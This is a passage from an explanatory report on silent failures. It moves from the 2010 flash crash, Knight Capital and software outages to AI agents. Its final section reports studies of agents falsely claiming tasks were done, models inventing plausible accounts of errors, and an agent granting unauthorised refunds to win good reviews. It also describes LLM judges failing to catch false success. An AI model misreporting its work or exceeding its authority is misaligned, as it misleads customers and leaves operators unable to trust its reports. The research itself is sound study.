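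Menkveld and Yueshen also offer a different explanation in another paper, *The Flash Crash*. Normally some traders keep the E-mini in line with funds that track the same index on the stock exchanges, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. The paper gives suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. It also finds that such an event can be extremely costly for the seller. If so, much of the loss fell on the firm that had delegated the sale, as it must for the market to check over-delegation. An earlier summary of the research, quoted on the blog of the brokerage Themis Trading, suggested that the crash came from the interaction of many traders and could not be blamed on one.

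In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The agency said that his conduct had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The audit-trail data that Kirilenko and colleagues used contain only completed trades, so they could not show the cancelled orders on which the accusation rested.

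Aldrich and colleagues obtained a fuller record of orders, timed to the millisecond and including those that never led to a trade. They found a build-up of sell orders in the hour before the crash, which fitted the accusation against Sarao. But these orders were priced well above the market, and such orders had almost no measurable effect on later prices. The researchers judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and found the regulators' 2010 explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some programs were monitoring those distant orders and stopped trading because of them. Nobody can rerun the day, and outsiders cannot see the instructions the programs were following.

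The same study raised doubts about how much the five-second pause helped end the crash. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they understood the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and the regulators' staffs did not think that delayed data were the main cause of the day's events.

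Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016), but neither charge depended on whether he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times, in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), said only that his trades "may have contributed", and BloombergQuint, in *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, reported that there was still considerable debate about how much he had contributed.

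### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's error was much easier to explain because the fault lay inside one company. The SEC described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The system contained old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the old code would not have stopped when an order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

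In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software flag that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the system's eight servers when copying over the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the scheme opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked properly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute that the fault lasted.

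At about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system began sending automated emails that named the faulty code, with the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before trading started. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody treated them as a sign of trouble.

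Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight could see a huge position growing but could not quickly tell what was creating it, because Knight put the unexplained trades into a holding account, the 33 Account, that also held positions from several other sources. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The main monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

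Staff then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. The harm was sudden and visible, but Knight could not attribute it during the 45 minutes of faulty trading.

Knight also had an earlier chance to learn from a smaller error. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem, but the SEC found that it had not considered more broadly whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems. Although Knight had noticed and traced the first error, it suffered one about 60 times as costly ten months later. The second loss left Knight short of the capital that regulators require, and within a year its parent company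 had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Rules that help people see and trace failures

Regulators acted before there was agreement on the cause of the flash crash. In May 2010, according to the SEC chairman's testimony that month, the exchanges proposed five-minute trading pauses for individual shares. In June the SEC approved a version for companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop across US markets for the next five. In September the SEC extended the pauses to about 1,000 large companies and to some funds. US exchanges later added price limits, which block trades outside a moving band around the recent price.

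Pauses and price limits work whatever the cause of a failure, because they depend only on the price. They also make the failure public and record when it happened, so regulators can sometimes respond long before anyone agrees on its cause. But these safeguards work only for fast failures in quantities that have a recognised normal range. A price that drifted 1% too low every month would never trigger a pause.

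The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls that block orders which look mistaken or would take the firm over its financial limits. Brokers must also keep a written description of those controls, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight was already subject to the rule when its system failed. Its description was incomplete, and its chief executive had signed a defective certificate in March 2012. The rule did not prevent the loss, but it made clear which controls Knight should have had, and the SEC based its case on the missing ones.

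Records are harder to combine for shares than for the E-mini because shares trade in many places at once. In their report on the flash crash, the regulators' staffs complained of differing data conventions and time lags. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database that follows each order for US shares and share options from when it is placed until it trades or is cancelled. Because the trail includes cancelled orders, it can show spoofing in those markets, which a list of completed trades cannot. The trail does not cover futures, so anyone investigating another E-mini crash would still have to match it with the CME's records.

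Other markets may lack these arrangements. Sterling had a flash crash on 7 October 2016. Most currency trading takes place between banks and on many separate platforms, with no central exchange to pause it and no single record of who traded. A currency crash can be as visible as the 2010 crash and even harder to trace.

### Trading harms that build up slowly

Some of the harm from automated trading is too small or too gradual to trigger any of these safeguards. Fast traders can profit by buying just before others update their prices. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on the three days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought and to stay higher for the next 20 seconds. The slower trader may lose a single price step, which is $12.50 on a contract worth about $50,000. It is debatable whether this is a harm or a fair price for quick service,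 but people who lose that little are unlikely to notice or complain.

A market can also become more fragile without any visible loss. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who trade on what companies are worth. That ratio can change over years while prices look normal.

Sarao's spoofing was a deliberate fraud, not a malfunction, but it shows how long people can miss small losses in one of the best-recorded markets in the world. *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*, a summary of his settlement, lists tens of thousands of attempts to manipulate the E-mini between April 2010 and April 2015, and successful manipulation on at least 12 days. The flash crash happened on one of those days, and even after the intense investigation that followed, he was not charged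 for almost five years.

The CFTC put the trader's profit at more than $40 million, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm that represented a whistleblower in the case. Spread evenly over five years, that is about $32,000 per trading day, in a market where the contracts traded each day were often worth more than $200 billion. Other traders' losses may differ from his profit, but the figure suggests that the daily harm was less than one part in a million of the value traded. The law firm says its client's information prompted the cases against him.

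## Software outages, monitoring and postmortems

Exchanges record every trade because buyers and sellers need proof of what they agreed. Most software leaves no such record unless a programmer writes code to produce one. A program that loses a customer's order may go on to the next one, and nobody may notice until the customer asks where the goods are. Companies that run large online services have spent years making failures like this easier to notice, date and trace.

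### Records, targets and alerts

Observability is the degree to which people can work out a system's internal state from the records it produces. Those records are traditionally logs, metrics and traces, as gpatney (2025) explains in *Paper Review*. A log has a time-stamped line for each event, such as a refused payment. A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as the share of payments that fail each minute. A trace follows one request through every program that handles it. If customers of an online shop complain that paying takes 20 seconds, the metrics show when the delay began, the traces show which program causes it, and that program's log may contain the error.

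Judging whether a service is good enough requires an objective as well as records. O'Reilly's *Learning from Failure* separates monitoring, which shows how a system is behaving, from objectives, which state how it should behave. A service-level objective might be that 99.9% of requests succeed each month. In a 30-day month, this allows about 43 minutes of complete failure. Engineers call that allowance the error budget. An objective of 99% would allow more than seven hours, and one of 99.99% just over four minutes.

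A partial failure uses up the budget more slowly. If 1% of requests fail, ten times the allowed rate, the month's budget runs out in three days. A company can set one alert to wake an engineer when the budget is running out that fast, and another to send a message for the morning when the loss is slower.

Many teams also agree that once they have used up the error budget, they will stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again. In a small way, this does what the proposed check on over-delegation is supposed to do, because taking too many risks automatically leads to caution. The objective stays fixed, so a service that gets slightly worse every month will eventually exceed its budget. But a fault that permanently breaks 0.05% of requests stays within the budget, even if it affects the same customers every time.

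### Undoing a change to test a cause

To find the cause of a failure, engineers usually start with the version history, a record of every change to the software, who made it and when. If errors began at 2:10 and somebody released new code at 2:05, they would suspect that code first.

Engineers can then roll back the software to its previous version, which may fix the problem and also tests whether the new code caused it. If the errors stop, the new code was probably the cause; otherwise, the engineers can look elsewhere. A rollback can give an answer in minutes, whereas the trial the insurer needed to explain its disputed claims would take months.

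A rollback can also go wrong. Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven working servers, which started the old, faulty code on those as well. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version still works under current conditions.

### Why engineers report more when nobody will punish them

After an outage, many software companies write a postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what staff did about it, its causes and the actions that should stop it happening again. Google's teams usually write one after a long enough outage, any loss of data or an emergency repair. They also write one when monitoring misses a problem and a person has to find it, so the gap in the monitoring gets attention along with the fault. Senior engineers review the drafts, and teams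 sometimes re-enact old incidents as training.

A postmortem is built around a timeline. Logs can supply much of it, but they rarely record why somebody acted as they did. Suppose an engineer deletes the wrong database because the screens for the real one and the test copy look identical. If she expects to lose her job, she may report only that the database became unavailable, which is true but wouldn't prevent the next mistake. If she feels safe, she will mention the screens, and the company can change the colour of one of them.

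John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, made this argument in a 2012 essay. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, the copy on his blog Kitchen Soap, describes a cycle that starts when a company punishes an engineer for an accident. Other engineers then keep quiet about details, managers know less about how people really do the work, faults stay hidden and the next accident becomes more likely. In a blameless postmortem, engineers can say what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. Etsy still expects them to help colleagues avoid the same error.

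Google's chapter cites Allspaw and traces the approach to health care and aviation. Etsy (2016) published a guide to running these meetings, in which Allspaw acknowledged that his essay gave a direction but no practical advice. Google is confident that postmortems have reduced its outages, but the chapter gives no figures and doesn't compare Google with companies that work differently, so the size of the effect is unknown.

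### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare (2025) describes in detail how these methods work during an outage. The company carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. A machine learning model scores each request for how likely it is to come from a program. The model relies on a list of traits, or features, and a database query produces a new copy of this list every five minutes.

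| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the access rules of a database |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff route two services around the failing software, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old copy |
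| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files, and a test with an old one succeeds |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |
| Evening | Cloudflare publishes its account |

The new access rules made the query list many features more than once, so the file doubled in size. The software that routes traffic had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use. The larger file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

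Cloudflare detected the outage in three minutes but took over two hours to identify the cause. It was updating the database in stages, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Internal faults rarely behave like that, so staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, hosted on another company's servers, also happened to go down, which made an attack seem more likely. Staff then tested whether the file was the cause by restoring the old version, and traffic recovered.

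If every request had failed from 11:28 to 14:30, the Cloudflare outage would have used up more than four months of the error budget for a 99.9% availability target. Outsiders could tell when it began without Cloudflare's help. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, puts the start at about 11:30 in its *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025). The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) was quoting the postmortem by the next day, so a rival could already have checked whether its own software crashed on an oversized file. ThousandEyes records another Cloudflare outage on 5 December.

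The same bad file also caused a quieter failure. Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which didn't crash or return errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to filter out bots would therefore have blocked large numbers of genuine visitors. If all of Cloudflare's customers had been on the older version, there would have been no surge of server errors, and the first sign of trouble might have been complaints from websites that had lost visitors.

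### Healthy readings from a failing system

Some software faults harm users while the monitoring looks normal, as happened with Cloudflare's older version. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied such cases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as one in which a system's own monitor reports it healthy, but at least one user, which may be a person or another program, observes that it is unhealthy. Based on their experience, they believe gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, though they don't publish a count.

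In one case, some customers' virtual machines (rented computers that exist only in software) lost their network connections. The monitor kept receiving a regular signal from the machines because another program on the same physical computer passed it on by a different route. No repair began until a user reported the problem.

Redundancy can spread the effects of a gray failure. Large data centres have many interchangeable network switches, and if one stops, traffic goes through the others. But a switch that drops only some of the data sent through it stays in use. Suppose there are ten main switches and one request needs 50 messages, each sent through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that at least one message goes through the faulty switch is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so nearly every request risks a delay.

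Gray failures are also hard to attribute. When a virtual machine crashed because it couldn't reach its disk, the fault could have been in computing, storage or the network. Huang and colleagues describe teams blaming one another because nobody had clear evidence. They recommend measuring a service from its users' position and combining observations from many parts of the system. They note that many gray failures eventually become complete failures. A program that slowly uses up a computer's memory, for example, first slows down and then crashes, at which point monitoring detects it.

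A monitor can also flag a working system as broken. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business during which health checks failed on working machines. Automatic systems took those machines out of service, leaving some customers short of capacity until engineers switched the automatic response off.

### Processors that get sums wrong

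Monitoring usually assumes that processors calculate correctly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook in which one didn't. A program that unpacked compressed files first checked that each file's size was above zero. The faulty processor sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that had contents, so the program skipped them, and they were missing from the database.

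Engineers logged every step across all the machines involved and traced the errors to one computer, whose own logs recorded no errors. After more tests, they found that a single core, one of the processor's calculating units, always gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines then found hundreds of faulty processors.

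In *Cores that don't count*, Google engineers Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) similarly found a few such cores per several thousand machines. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes their account of a core that encrypted data wrongly but reversed the error when decrypting. The data looked perfect on that core, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

These faults can take months to find even when a company is looking for them. Meta (2022) compared quick tests that ran alongside normal work with slower tests that waited for a suitable opportunity. The quick tests found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the slower tests could take about six months to find the same ones. Only the slower tests could find the remaining 30%. Meta (2025) estimates that about one device in a thousand has such a fault, and warns that corrupted values can make the training of an AI model appear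 to progress when the model isn't improving. This may go unnoticed for weeks or months.

### What public incident reports leave out

Cloudflare's account is unusually full, and most incidents never get a public one. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), which collects public reports of software failures, held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations by March 2022 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). That is about three per organisation over 14 years. By comparison, Nash cites data on 3,334 incidents from just three companies.

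Companies mostly choose which incidents to report publicly. AWS commits to a public summary when an incident has broad and significant impact on customers, so a fault that badly harms a few customers for a year may never qualify. The VOID therefore records what companies disclose, not how often their software fails. InfoQ reports that 53% of the incidents in the database ended for outsiders within two hours, which might partly reflect which incidents companies are willing to describe.

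Only a quarter of the reports identified a root cause, according to *Verica launches database for sharing IT incident reports*. Nash doubts that identifying more root causes would help, because complex systems usually fail for several reasons at once. Naming one cause tends to end the investigation, and it can make people less willing to admit mistakes.

Average repair time is a popular measure of whether a company is getting better at handling failures. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* explains that the measure came from manufacturing, where it tracked how long workers took to fix a broken part. Software repair times vary much more. Suppose a company has nine incidents of 30 minutes and one of 20 hours in one quarter, an average of 147 minutes. If staff fix everything 10% faster the next quarter, but two of the ten incidents are long ones, the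 average rises to 238 minutes.

Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested this by simulation, using the records of the three companies that Nash mentions. Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for* reports that the average repair time got worse in 38% of the runs for one company, 40% for another and 20% for the third, even though the simulated improvement always worked.

Average repair time is even less useful for silent failures. If a company measures repair time from when staff learn of a problem, a fault that nobody noticed for a year can be recorded as a two-hour repair, and a fault that nobody finds is left out of the average.

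### Which assumptions hold for delegated decisions

Service-level objectives and tests depend on somebody knowing the correct result. A web page loads or it doesn't, and 1.1⁵³ has one value. Some delegated decisions allow a similar check later, as when a shop compares an automated order with what it sold. A lender can see which borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. To check a refused refund or a rejected job application, somebody has to review the case, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

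A company could still set an objective for such decisions. Suppose the firm with the automated refund system allowed wrongful refusals in 3% of its 1,000 monthly requests and rechecked 100 random cases every month. After 15 months the true rate would be 5%, but about one in four monthly samples would still contain three errors or fewer, so the system would appear to meet the objective. A web service avoids this problem because it can check every request automatically at almost no cost.

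Engineers also rely on being able to reproduce a fault and then make it go away. A company that keeps the exact inputs and software version can rerun an automated decision, although an AI system based on a language model may answer differently the second time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how such a system may also turn an error into a plausible answer. But rerunning a refund refusal shows only that the system still refuses. A rollback wouldn't have helped either, because the customers had changed while the software stayed the same. Meta's engineers can't always reproduce even processor faults, since these may depend on the data, voltage and temperature.

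The most important assumption for competition is that operators suffer from their own failures. Cloudflare's customers pay it to keep their websites available, so it had a strong reason to act within minutes. Faulty processors raise no alarm, but they damage Meta's data and waste its computing time, and the company has been testing for them for years. The refund system's owner has much less reason to look for errors, because they save it money on refunds. A lender that wrongly turns down good applicants loses the interest they would have paid, but that loss does not appear in its accounts.

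## Silent errors in AI agents and models

An AI agent built on a language model can both make a decision and carry it out. The model writes a request to a software tool, such as a customer database or a payment service. An ordinary program, often called the harness, runs the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until it writes a final message to the person who set the task.

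Suppose a customer of the kitchen equipment company asks to cancel an order for pans. The order service is overloaded, so it returns yesterday's stored copy, which shows the pans still in the warehouse, although they left that morning. The agent sends a cancellation, which the dispatch service accepts and then ignores because the pans have gone. The agent tells the customer that the order is cancelled and an $84 refund is on its way. No program has logged an error, and the company's records show a request resolved in 40 seconds, so the customer finds out about the mistake when the pans arrive.

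This failure could stay silent only if a tool returned a plausible but wrong value and the agent carried on, then reported success in its closing message. Researchers tested all three steps in 2026.

### Wrong values that look right

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six language models 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in simulated software and planned a single fault in 80% of the 1,920 runs. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: a tool took too long to respond, disappeared, or rejected an input because the input's name had changed. The fourth kind let the tool call succeed but corrupted the answer, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

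Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. Some corrupted values were impossible, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. The rates for the three explicit errors were within a point of one another, although each error needed a different response. This suggests the agents reacted to the error message and paid much less attention to whether the content made sense.

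The 58.8% figure probably overstates how often the agents responded to the corruption, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the tool had worked correctly. If they raised false alarms equally often in the corrupted runs, the corruption itself drew a response in only about 44% of the runs without a false alarm. The equivalent figure for explicit errors is about 88%.

Simple remedies did not help. Kraishan told one pair of models to check every tool result, and their detection rate for corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, flagged problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

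Checking the records afterwards would not have revealed much either. Runs with a corrupted value ended with the same stored data as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. When an agent only reads a wrong value, the error affects what it tells the user but not the database.

The experiment has limits. Another language model judged whether each reply treated the result as a problem, and its judgments matched a human's in 86% of a sample of 92 runs. The six models were no longer among the strongest by 2026.

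### False success

A false success is a run in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the records show that it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often this happens in two public test suites. One, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and compares the final database with the correct one. Eight families of models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or about 6% of all runs, the agent told the customer the job was done. In another 753, it admitted it had failed, asked a question or passed the customer to a person. The remaining failures were ambiguous.

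In the other suite, AppWorld, agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps and finish by recording either "success" or "fail". Agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. That figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded success when they finished. It also excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The result shows that false success is common in some designs, but the agents ran on old models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so it is not an estimate for the agents companies use now.

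The rate also varied widely in tau2-bench, which tested the newer models. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. They made up almost half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when the other party can verify them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one of the three settings allowed such checks.

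Companies often use a second language model to review an agent's work. Advani tested five such judges with five different instructions, and also gave three of them the full task requirements. Each judge's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. On AppWorld, where the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

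The judges did poorly because they took confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. In tau2-bench, they compared pairs of failed runs in which one agent claimed success and the other admitted failure. At least 70% of the time, they rated the one that admitted failure as more likely to have failed. AppWorld's agents write no closing message, and there the judges took long sequences of actions as evidence of completion, even when the agent had only read data.

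A much simpler program, which learned from the wording of past runs, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. The program also has to be trained on runs whose true outcome is known, and its score fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse. A company would therefore have to check some of its own cases by hand first.

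### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that warning an agent about a wrong value is usually not enough, even when software detects the error as it arrives. An API lets one program request data from another, and some APIs silently ignore any part of a request they don't recognise. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 made at least one error of this kind. Ten returned the count for the whole database when a filter's name was slightly wrong, and in one case the answer was 691 times too large.

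A harness can catch some of these errors without having the right answer to compare against. Suppose a database holds 60 liver samples and an agent queries its API for the number that came from women. The API ignores the condition on sex and returns 60. The harness then queries for the number that did not come from women and gets 60 again. The two counts should add up to 60 but add up to 120, so at least one of them is wrong.

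Dip and colleagues built a test catalogue of 400 records with faults like this one and ran seven openly available models on it. They compared several ways of using the check:

| What the harness did when the check failed | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Right answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it ran no check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
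| Warned it and allowed the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warnings reached the agents, but they usually reported the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Withholding values worked only when the harness had evidence to act on. When a judge model without the check's results decided which values to block, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6.1% when those results were used.

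Withholding left many questions unanswered. When there was a fault, the agents said that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs, and right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The overall effect depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of the requests met a fault, an unguarded agent asked 100 questions would give about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones. With withholding, it would give about 65 right answers and two wrong ones, and decline the other 33 questions. But a customer who can't check the answers would see only that the unguarded agent answers more questions, about 90 in 100 compared with 67.

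Stronger models were not safer by default. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three OpenAI models in the study, gave wrong counts in 89.4% of faulty runs, though a warning cut this to 11.3%. The two smaller models still got more than half of the answers wrong after a warning. Withholding brought the rate for all three to 1.4% or less. Company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs of these runs, so outsiders can't recheck them.

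The check also misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after finishing the method, withholding answers reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5% and halved the right ones.

### Eight weeks of one running assistant

Experiments like these show whether an agent reacts to a planted fault within a single task. Measuring how long real faults last requires following a system in daily use. Wu did this with a personal assistant that runs on one computer, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its results through messaging apps. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal.

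The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name the software reserved for a control function. From then on, the model answered every message with only an acknowledgement code, which another program removed, so the user received nothing. In the longest, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied the scheduled program access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

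In some failures, a language model turned an error into plausible text. In one case, a malformed character cut short a request and a server returned an error code. A logging mistake then saved the error message among notes that a later job would summarise. The language model doing that job had been told to look for themes, and it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received this analysis in a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" and considers it worse than gray failure, in which monitoring misses the problem, because the user also receives a convincing false account. The most important part of the repair was a tiny change that sent log messages elsewhere.

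Another job read a list of research papers related to the user's project and falsely announced that the project had been publicly released. No component had failed, and the papers were real. The list had no label identifying its source, and the model made up an explanation.

About 70% of the incidents came to light when someone read the system's output and thought it looked wrong, or noticed that something had not arrived. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, and says this still finds more than the automated checks do. Tests found almost none of the incidents, partly because Wu selected silent incidents, which exclude any fault that a test catches immediately.

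Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the system's audit could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the thing that failed. The checks added afterwards would wholly or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. But the checks can fail silently too. For months, 67 of them ran no code and reported success, which Wu discovered by deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught.

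These figures come from one system with one unusually attentive user. Wu and the AI model Claude, which helped build the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the failures. No independent person checked the classification. The 87% is the operators' judgement of their own repairs. The study shows that a heavily tested agent can fail unnoticed for weeks, but not how often this happens with other agents.

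Evidence from larger companies is thinner. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes unnamed commercial systems that process about a billion events a day. In one, a customer-profile service kept timing out and returned old or default values instead of an error, so the system wrongly approved some requests while its logs showed no failures. In another, the first step confused two similar clients, and every later step processed the wrong one. Staff took several days to discover the mistake. Pandey gives no counts of such failures, so these cases are only illustrations.

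Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, a summary of a CNBC report on "silent failure at scale", adds two anecdotes. A drinks manufacturer made too many cans because its system did not recognise the holiday labels, and a customer service agent granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. Unlike the wrongful refund refusals in the earlier example, each error cost the company money, so losses in its accounts would eventually give it a reason to investigate.

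### A month of worse answers from Claude

The underlying model can also get worse while every request still returns an answer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, which intermittently lowered the quality of responses in August 2025. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker wording more often than it should have.

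Users started to complain about the quality of Claude's output in early August. Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of the three bugs behind the decline. The first, a routing bug, affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. The other ran from 26 August to 5 September. Briefly's digest *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* says that the decline at first looked like ordinary variation. In its worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted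 the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

A small fault in a language model is hard to detect because the model gives some poor answers even when it is working properly. Suppose that 10% of answers are normally poor and a fault raises this to 11%. If a company scored 100 test questions a day and used the best statistical test, with one false alarm per 1,000 days, it would need about 56 days to detect the change. With 1,000 questions a day, it would need about ten days.

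Unlike the refund system's customers, many of Claude's users worked with the same model every day on tasks they understood, such as programming, and could compare experiences in public. This helped them notice the decline, but they could not have traced it to a routing error on Anthropic's servers.

### Why collections of failures miss the silent ones

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, into 12 overlapping types. They classed 56 incidents (8%) as accumulated drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour moved away from its intended role or its users' wishes over repeated use. In 152 incidents (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people.

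Drift may account for a larger share of agent failures than the 8% in these collections, which rely on public reports. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, failures that nobody noticed rarely appear in them. Even the recorded drift cases tend to be conspicuous. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist abuse within 16 hours of its release in 2016, and customers of an office vending business run by Claude talked it into lowering its prices over three weeks until the business went broke.

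The collections include the following two errors, which went unnoticed at first, because someone eventually checked. An academic outside Deloitte found invented references in a report that the consulting firm had sold to an Australian government department for A$440,000. Lovable, a tool that builds websites, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with that fault.

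The overlap between the collections shows how much they miss, even among failures that people have noticed. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one collection with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate fish populations. If every incident were equally likely to enter each collection, and the two collected independently, there would be about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which the collections hold 30. The true number is probably higher, because a widely reported incident is likely to enter both. This method cannot count failures that have no chance of entering either collection.

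Delayed discovery adds to the undercount of silent failures. Suppose ten loud failures and ten silent ones begin every month, and each silent one stays hidden for two years. After the first year, a collection could contain all 120 loud failures and none of the 120 silent ones, so a reader would see no evidence in it that silent failures exist.

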